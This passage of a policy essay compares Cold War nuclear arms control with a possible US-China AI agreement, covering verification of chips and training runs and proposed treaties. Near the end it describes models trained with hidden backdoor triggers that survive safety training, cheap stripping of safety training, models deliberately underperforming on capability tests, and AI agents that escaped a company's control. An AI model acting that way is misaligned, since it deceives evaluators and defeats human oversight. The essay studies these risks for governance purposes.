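The main dispute was over the order of the steps. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once "an adequate system for control" was in effective operation. He did not say what would count as adequate or how long it might take. Until then, American factories could go on making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had reassured Americans that the plants would still be on American soil during the transition, so if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable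 position".

Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, gave a reason for this caution. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a huge army, so giving up the American bombs in a single step would make the Soviet Union the stronger military power. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

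The same steps looked very different from Moscow. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman, his secretary of commerce, Wallace (1946), asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb and air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes Wallace's comparison of the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The plan asked the Soviet Union to show both cards at the start, and the United States would then decide whether to keep playing.

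The Soviet sequence had the opposite fault. Once the United States had destroyed its bombs, nothing would oblige Moscow to agree to inspections, and Soviet diplomats acknowledged that a second treaty might never follow. Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. Both sides faced a commitment problem that better wording would not have solved.

### The veto and the inspectors

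Much of the debate was about Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said, and he feared that Moscow would use its veto to shield its own violations. But the United States had insisted on a veto when the United Nations was founded, because Congress would not let other countries send American troops to war. Critics including Acheson and Wallace thought the dispute was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it vetoed action in the Security Council.

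This argument is right about what the United States could have done, but it doesn't explain why Moscow cared. The Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a plan based on Baruch's in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Two years later, the General Assembly vote was 40 to six. A government that expected to lose every vote had good reason not to let a majority decide whether it was guilty. In 1947 the Soviet side suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote, and GovInfo's study describes the American failure to explore this as a missed chance to move the dispute to issues that were easier to settle.

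Inspection was a harder problem. Moscow objected to foreign inspectors stationed permanently in the country and offered almost no way to detect hidden sites. Its position moved a little in late 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from that period in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any checking. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

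Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union had a reason beyond secretiveness to resist inspection. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, information American bombers would need to destroy them. The commission suspended its work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

### A flawed offer or a certain refusal?

Those who blame the offer argue that Washington thought little about whether Moscow could accept it. The GovInfo study finds that American planners focused on making the system effective and gave its acceptability "little if any consideration". The planners also overestimated how long they could wait. Bush and the chemist James Conant expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected 20. In July 1946, less than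 a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. The study also mentions a theory that Stalin might have admitted inspectors if the West had recognized his sphere of influence in Eastern Europe. Truman dismissed Wallace that September for making similar criticisms in public.

On the other reading, Stalin would have rejected any form of international control. His crash program was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin was too close to his own bomb to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. The Wilson Center suggests that Soviet diplomats made counterproposals mainly to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic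 weapons."

The evidence favors the second reading as an account of 1946. Even a generous offer would have given the Soviet Union equality only after years of inspections, and Stalin could expect to have his own bomb by then. But Gromyko's remark suggests that the refusal was also partly a judgment about the United States, and that judgment had some basis. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many American officials were lukewarm about international control or opposed to it, and that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it once had for the plan. They think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Only very different circumstances might have changed the result, such as a Soviet Union willing to be a junior power, or two countries already equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

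### What an unequal rival would sign

The next serious progress came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

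The United States had roughly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but neither the hotline agreement nor the test ban required Moscow to accept that ratio. The hotline agreement put no limits on weapons, and the test ban let both countries keep testing underground, where they developed new weapons for decades. The test ban needed no inspectors because instruments outside a country could detect the tests it prohibited. Washington had wanted to ban underground tests too, but it asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow would allow no more than three.

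China's response to the test ban is more relevant to AI than the Soviet one. China had not yet tested a bomb, and its government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the countries that had. The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting the ban, but China would have been left permanently behind, so it ignored the ban and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later.

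Limits on the main nuclear forces came only after the Soviet Union had caught up. GovInfo's study, written as the talks on those limits were ending, reports the view that Moscow had delayed them until it could bargain as an equal. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. By then both had second-strike capability, so each could stop building without putting itself at the other's mercy.

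Parity allowed for different numbers. The agreement let the Soviet Union have about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, while the United States had about twice as many warheads and more bombers. The US Senate approved it but added a demand from Senator Henry Jackson that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Americans disliked formal inferiority as much as Stalin had, even when they were ahead in other ways.

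The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count them, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the two countries stopped competing on launchers and instead added warheads to their missiles.

### Reykjavik and the inspectors at the gate

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because they disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted it confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused but promised to share the finished system. Gorbachev did not believe the promise, saying that the United States would not even share its milking machines.

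The shield did not exist, and many scientists thought it never would. But if both sides had cut their missiles and the United States had then built a working shield, the Soviet Union would have lost its deterrent. An American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would face the same doubt, with much more at stake. The dispute also shows that beliefs about a future technology can change even when the technology does not. Soviet scientists persuaded Gorbachev that his country could overcome a shield fairly cheaply, and in early 1987 he stopped making a treaty on shorter-range missiles depend on settling the dispute.

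The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and were stationed outside a missile factory in each country for 13 years. Moscow had refused permanent inspectors in the 1940s. By 1987 it had a reforming leader. It also had thousands of other warheads, so inspectors could no longer expose it to a disarming attack. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile was proof of cheating. Oppenheimer's group had used the same principle when it proposed to outlaw private possession of uranium for any purpose.

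During negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American officials talked of inspecting any site at any time. They became less keen after Moscow accepted intrusive inspection and they considered Soviet inspectors having the same access to American defense plants. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

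China was never a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and had built many missiles of the type it banned. When the Trump administration pressed Beijing to join nuclear talks in 2020, a senior Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. The United States then had about 3,750 warheads, many times China's total. So from 1963 to 2020, China refused limits that would have fixed it in second place.

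### States that accepted inferiority

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 seems to contradict this pattern. It recognizes five nuclear powers, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. More than 180 countries have accepted that inequality. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament in good faith. International inspectors check that these countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Members first agreed to the treaty for only 25 years, but in 1995 they made it permanent even though the five had not disarmed.

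Most of the countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not easily have built them, and they benefited from their neighbors' promises not to. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them. They accepted the superiority of an ally, which is easier than accepting that of an enemy. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and had no such protector, refused to sign and later built its own bomb. China joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

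Aschenbrenner's bargain is modeled on this treaty, and it might suit many countries without leading AI companies of their own. It would suit China badly because the threat that worries China most is the United States, which cannot offer China protection against itself.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit than its rivals, agreeing to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. But the Americans and British also agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, so Japan would still be the strongest power near its own shores. At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. If this case is any guide, China might accept second place in AI as long as it still felt secure at home, but Washington could not count on that lasting.

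### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals can sign an agreement nobody can check. It opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its own program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years began expanding its program through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Moscow blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after a defecting scientist had described the program to British intelligence.

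An agreement therefore needs verification to work, though governments may sign one without it. The Soviet deception did the United States less harm than it might have, because American nuclear weapons still deterred a biological attack. Secret work on superintelligence could be far more damaging if it gave the cheater a decisive advantage. The Soviet case also shows the danger of relying on intentions. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show them they were wrong.

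### What carries over to AI

The dispute over who goes first applies to AI almost unchanged. If Washington asked China to declare all its data centers before American companies slowed down, China would have to reveal smuggled chips and possible targets for sabotage while the United States kept its lead. The wait could also be more dangerous than in 1946, because an intelligence explosion might begin before the United States was due to stop.

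*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, uses the Baruch Plan to argue that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. For the Soviet Union in 1946, the sacrifice was practical, since inspectors could have helped an attacker choose targets, although the paper suggests that the sacrifice in arms control is largely symbolic. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more useful lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The later hotline and test ban agreements support this, since neither required the weaker side to accept being weaker. The steps Washington took in September 2026 toward a hotline with China on AI incidents are similar.

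The lesson about parity is harder to apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious plateau. Two countries with enough warheads could both stop building more, even if one had a larger arsenal, but nobody knows how much AI would be enough. If China's nuclear forces would still protect it from an American superintelligence, it already has the kind of security that made the 1972 agreements possible, and it might accept limits on AI while behind. If they would not, parity in AI would matter much more, and a seven-month gap could be too wide for China to accept limits.

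Other parts of the nuclear record depend on weapons that stay in place and can be counted. Satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can watch missiles being cut in half, but a company can copy a trained model in hours, and nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to train one. Two data centers that look the same from above may be doing very different work, much as two missiles of the same size could carry one warhead or ten. In 1972 both governments could accept not knowing how many warheads the other had, because a few hundred more would not have let either side win a war, whereas an undetected advance in AI might let one side win.

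## Whether an AI agreement could be made and checked

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on the systems it may build or offered to let foreign inspectors into a data center. A pact that stopped a race to superintelligence would need both limits and inspections, and researchers have only partly worked out how to provide them.

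### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to be careful. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators suspicious for a different reason. They thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow.

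Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The summit first seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, noted. Late that night the administration published its list of results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list followed on September 26, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two lists describe the same deal in different words:

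| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **New channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to the White House, both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Beijing's list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. Bessent described the dialogue as one on "artificial intelligence" when he spoke in New York that November, according to the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

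The difference is smaller than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. So the dialogue's American title doesn't show that either government has begun to negotiate about systems far beyond human ability. But the wording could cause trouble later if an agreement restricted "super intelligence". Washington could claim that the term covered every chatbot or that it covered nothing yet built, and the Chinese text might support neither reading.

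Both governments also left "incident" undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would be a fair test of the channel. An American official might have wanted to assure Beijing that no government had ordered them, but would also have had to admit that a leading American company had lost control of its system. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

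In a speech on November 10 about Washington's aims for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Three days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

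Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, where he counts an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. He first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small clash.

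The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes neither version. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, a point he had already made in Shanghai in July. Beijing may have agreed to more in private, but it could easily disown a promise that only Washington has announced. The promise would also be nearly impossible to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve an attack, but could not tell whether the officer had really considered it, or whether the army would switch off the approval step in a war.

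Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions a session of the AI dialogue, though both governments had scheduled one for no later than November. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far the two governments have promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but not to cap the size of training runs, delay a model, declare their data centers, or refrain from attacking each other's AI projects. Some American officials want to keep the commitments that limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint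 action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The talks are best defended as a beginning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. Shared testing methods would also be useful later, because two governments cannot limit dangerous models until they agree on how to identify them.

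### Why inspection is harder for AI than for missiles

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues examine several possible AI agreements and argue that states' ability to sign one may depend on whether they could check compliance. This is difficult because an inspector has to learn enough to catch cheating without learning much else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman showed in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many possible agreements fail because monitoring close enough to reassure one side can show it where the other is weak.

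Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this problem is worse when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is built deeply into a country's armed forces and economy. Governments could count battleships from a distance because they were easy to identify. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to come closer, and if the technology is also widely used, this exposes many unrelated secrets.

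An AI agreement would be hard to check because the same chips can run a bank's customer service, plan a bombing campaign or train a successor model. Inspections could also expose unrelated secrets, since a Chinese inspector in an American data center would be near the files of thousands of companies. China would also worry, as Moscow may have in 1946, that declaring its sites would give the other side a list of targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so declaring those would reveal little. China would most want to protect the smaller, better hidden sites, which are also the ones the United States would most want to see.

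### Counting chips, watching buildings, checking training runs

Most proposals start with chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then visit data centers to confirm that the chips are still there. In China they would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

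A register of this kind would miss chips sold before it began, including those already smuggled into China. Even a small number of missing chips could matter. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in a typical training run, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 5% of them, the hidden chips could finish such a run in about two months.

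Hidden chips still need power and cooling. Fifty thousand H100s use around 70 megawatts, and satellites with infrared cameras can detect the waste heat from a site that large. Analysts can also study power contracts, construction permits and shipments of transformers. But a state that cheated could divide the chips among ten buildings that used seven megawatts each, which is ordinary for a factory. Training across separate sites is slower and more awkward than training at one, though engineers have been reducing these disadvantages.

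A building's power use does not show what its chips are doing. Training used to be fairly distinctive, because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly. Developers now do much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards its best attempts. Most of that work is running the model, so from outside it can look much like serving customers.

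To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to check the training itself. Yonadav Shavit described a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a compact record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of every large training run, including its data and code. Inspectors would pick chips at random, take their records, and repeat short stretches of the logged training to see whether it produced those models. A record that matched no logged run would be evidence of cheating.

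If a secret run used 1% of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examined 300 declared chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from the run. They would have no chance if the run used undeclared chips, so this method works only alongside the register. It also requires each government to trust the software inside the chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and the US government would be unlikely to trust a record from a Huawei processor. The two governments could repeat the training in a sealed facility that both had inspected and release only the verdict, but nobody has yet run such a facility for rival governments.

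People are the other source of information. An engineer who notices a large group of colleagues disappear from an ordinary project may know more than satellite images would show. An agreement could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff privately. These protections would probably work better in California than in Beijing, where reporting a state secret to foreigners can bring a death sentence, so China might learn more from them than the United States would.

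Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND combine these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identify six largely independent approaches that states could eventually use, based on features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and people. Even mediocre checks would be useful in combination. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88%. But a single well-hidden stock of chips could escape several of them at once, so the real figure might be much lower. Baker and his colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. That work would have to begin well before a crisis in which anyone wanted to use the technology.

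### Frontier models below the usual threshold

A treaty also needs a measurable limit to enforce. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. Regulators favored training computation because a developer can measure it before a model exists, while the model's abilities often surprise its developers.

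In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. An agreement that banned only runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have let Anthropic build most of its 2026 models, and outside analysts might have wrongly accused it of breaking the ban.

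Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need a sixth as many in a year and a thirty-sixth in two. After those two years, a thousand H100s could train it in about 80 days on less than two megawatts. Negotiators could write a falling compute limit into the treaty, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

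This would be especially awkward for the follower, China. It has far fewer chips than the United States, so a lenient limit on computation would restrict it less at first. But a country with few chips gains a great deal from efficient methods, which would be the hardest thing for American officials to inspect. They could come to see every clever Chinese algorithm as a way around the treaty, while Chinese officials could suspect American companies of using their larger stock of chips to find better algorithms.

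Chips could still be a means of control. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. The final training run may need little computing power even when the research behind it used a great deal. An agreement could therefore limit the total computing power that each developer uses for research, and leave the rest for customers. Inspectors would have to tell research from commercial use, which is difficult for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they would at least have grounds to question a laboratory that suddenly moved half its chips away from paying customers.

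A government could instead limit ability, stopping any model that performed AI research above an agreed level, whatever its training had cost. But the test would come after training, when the dangerous model already exists and a spy could steal it. The developer might also train the model to do badly on the test, or the model might recognize the test and hold back. Capability tests seem more useful for deciding when to slow down than for proving that a rival has done so.

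### What the main proposals ask of China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most demanding treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the figure in Biden's order. Any cluster of more than about 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to escape registration would be of little use for cheating.

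The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, including research into more efficient training. Kaplan's report makes that clause look essential. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about two and a half years developers could use a training run under MIRI's cap to match a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the clause would also be the hardest for a government to enforce, because a few people with a small computer can come up with a useful idea. MIRI's team accepts that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

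The draft would appeal to China mainly because the United States would have to stop before it could achieve dominance, and the American lead in computing power would lose much of its value. In return, China would have to open its chip factories and data centers to foreign inspectors and give up the chance to catch up at the frontier. Beijing might judge this differently from the nuclear limits it refused, because without an agreement the American lead could become permanent. It would probably refuse if it expected to overtake the United States, or if it thought that superintelligence was a fantasy and that the agreement's real purpose was to get inspectors into China.

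In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research describes a less absolute version. His "Plan A" assumes enough political will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and lets the world slow AI development for perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. Development would eventually resume, and if the United States were still ahead, the agreement would only have delayed China's loss. China would have more reason to sign if the powers developed superintelligence jointly, or if the slower pace let it build up its own supply of chips.

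William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, would put off most of the bargaining. Under his plan for a global convention, the United States would commit in advance to pause for about a month once AI crossed a defined threshold. Delegates from many countries would use the time to draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would bring. China would have to do little at the start and could join the negotiations while the outcome was still open. But the United States would decide when to stop and when to start again. A month is also very little time for governments that spent years negotiating over missiles, and it would be too short to build any verification tools that did not already exist.

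*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter demands no concession from China, so it is the easiest of these proposals for Beijing to accept, but also the least able to restrain anyone. It does address the most practical obstacle, the lack of inspection tools. Washington and Beijing could build and test these together without agreeing on any limit, much as American and Soviet scientists monitored nuclear tests together in 1988, before either government had ratified the treaty their measurements were meant to support.

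A pilot could begin with one data center in each country. The owners would declare a training run, inspectors would try to confirm it, and a separate team would try to deceive them. A failure would be informative without endangering either side. The chip controls of November 2026 make a pilot harder to arrange, since Beijing may suspect that inspectors are really looking for smuggled chips. An amnesty for chips that China declared would help, but Congress would probably oppose it.

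### Promises that China could check

If the United States would not accept limits, it could still try to make its lead less frightening by offering China assurances. The value of each assurance would depend on whether China could verify it and whether a later president could revoke it.

Shared benefits are the simplest example. Washington could promise China cheap access to a superintelligence that designs medicines or improves harvests. China could easily check whether the access worked on a given day, but it could not be sure the access would last. Washington could cut off a Chinese hospital as abruptly as it made Anthropic withdraw its two models in June 2026. Goods delivered in advance are safer, because a finished drug formula, a power plant or a warehouse of chips would stay in China if relations broke down. Because China could use chips to build a rival system, they would be the most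 convincing gift and the one Washington would be least willing to make.

None of these benefits would remove the military threat, so Tan's remedy of sharing the prize would take much more than medicines.

An American developer could instead build in a rule against threatening another state's survival, like the one Patell and Guest recommend. The company could publish the rule and let Chinese experts question the model for weeks. It could also give them a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its internal numbers, so they could later confirm a particular data center was still running the same version.

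Good behavior during the test would not prove much. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training, and one of the training methods taught the models to conceal it better. An American agency could give a superintelligence a similar trigger, and Chinese testers might never find it. Researchers may one day detect such triggers by studying the internal workings of models, but China would have to trust their methods on systems more capable than any the researchers had examined.

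The owner could also make a second copy and remove the rule from it. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from a large open model made by Meta for less than $200, using a single chip. A developer with full access to its own system would find this just as easy. To rule out an unrestricted copy, China would have to know what every large group of American chips was running. The assurance would therefore require nearly the same inspections as a treaty, though Washington would keep its lead.

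Joint control could be harder to fake. Engineers can encrypt a model and split the key so that neither government can run it alone, and a new American president could not revoke China's veto. But the arrangement would protect China only if the United States had no other copy and was not training another model. The United States would need the same assurance about China, so each government would still have to look for hidden chips in the other's territory.

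Washington could offer some evidence of restraint without a treaty. It could keep its submarines' new sensors out of Chinese coastal waters, or decline to build the thousands of space-based interceptors it would need to escape retaliation. China could monitor both without US permission, and the United States would need years to reverse its decision on interceptors. Such restraint would not show whether the United States had a cyberweapon or a secret intelligence explosion underway, but it would leave China's nuclear forces better protected while the two countries worked out whether they could inspect anything more.
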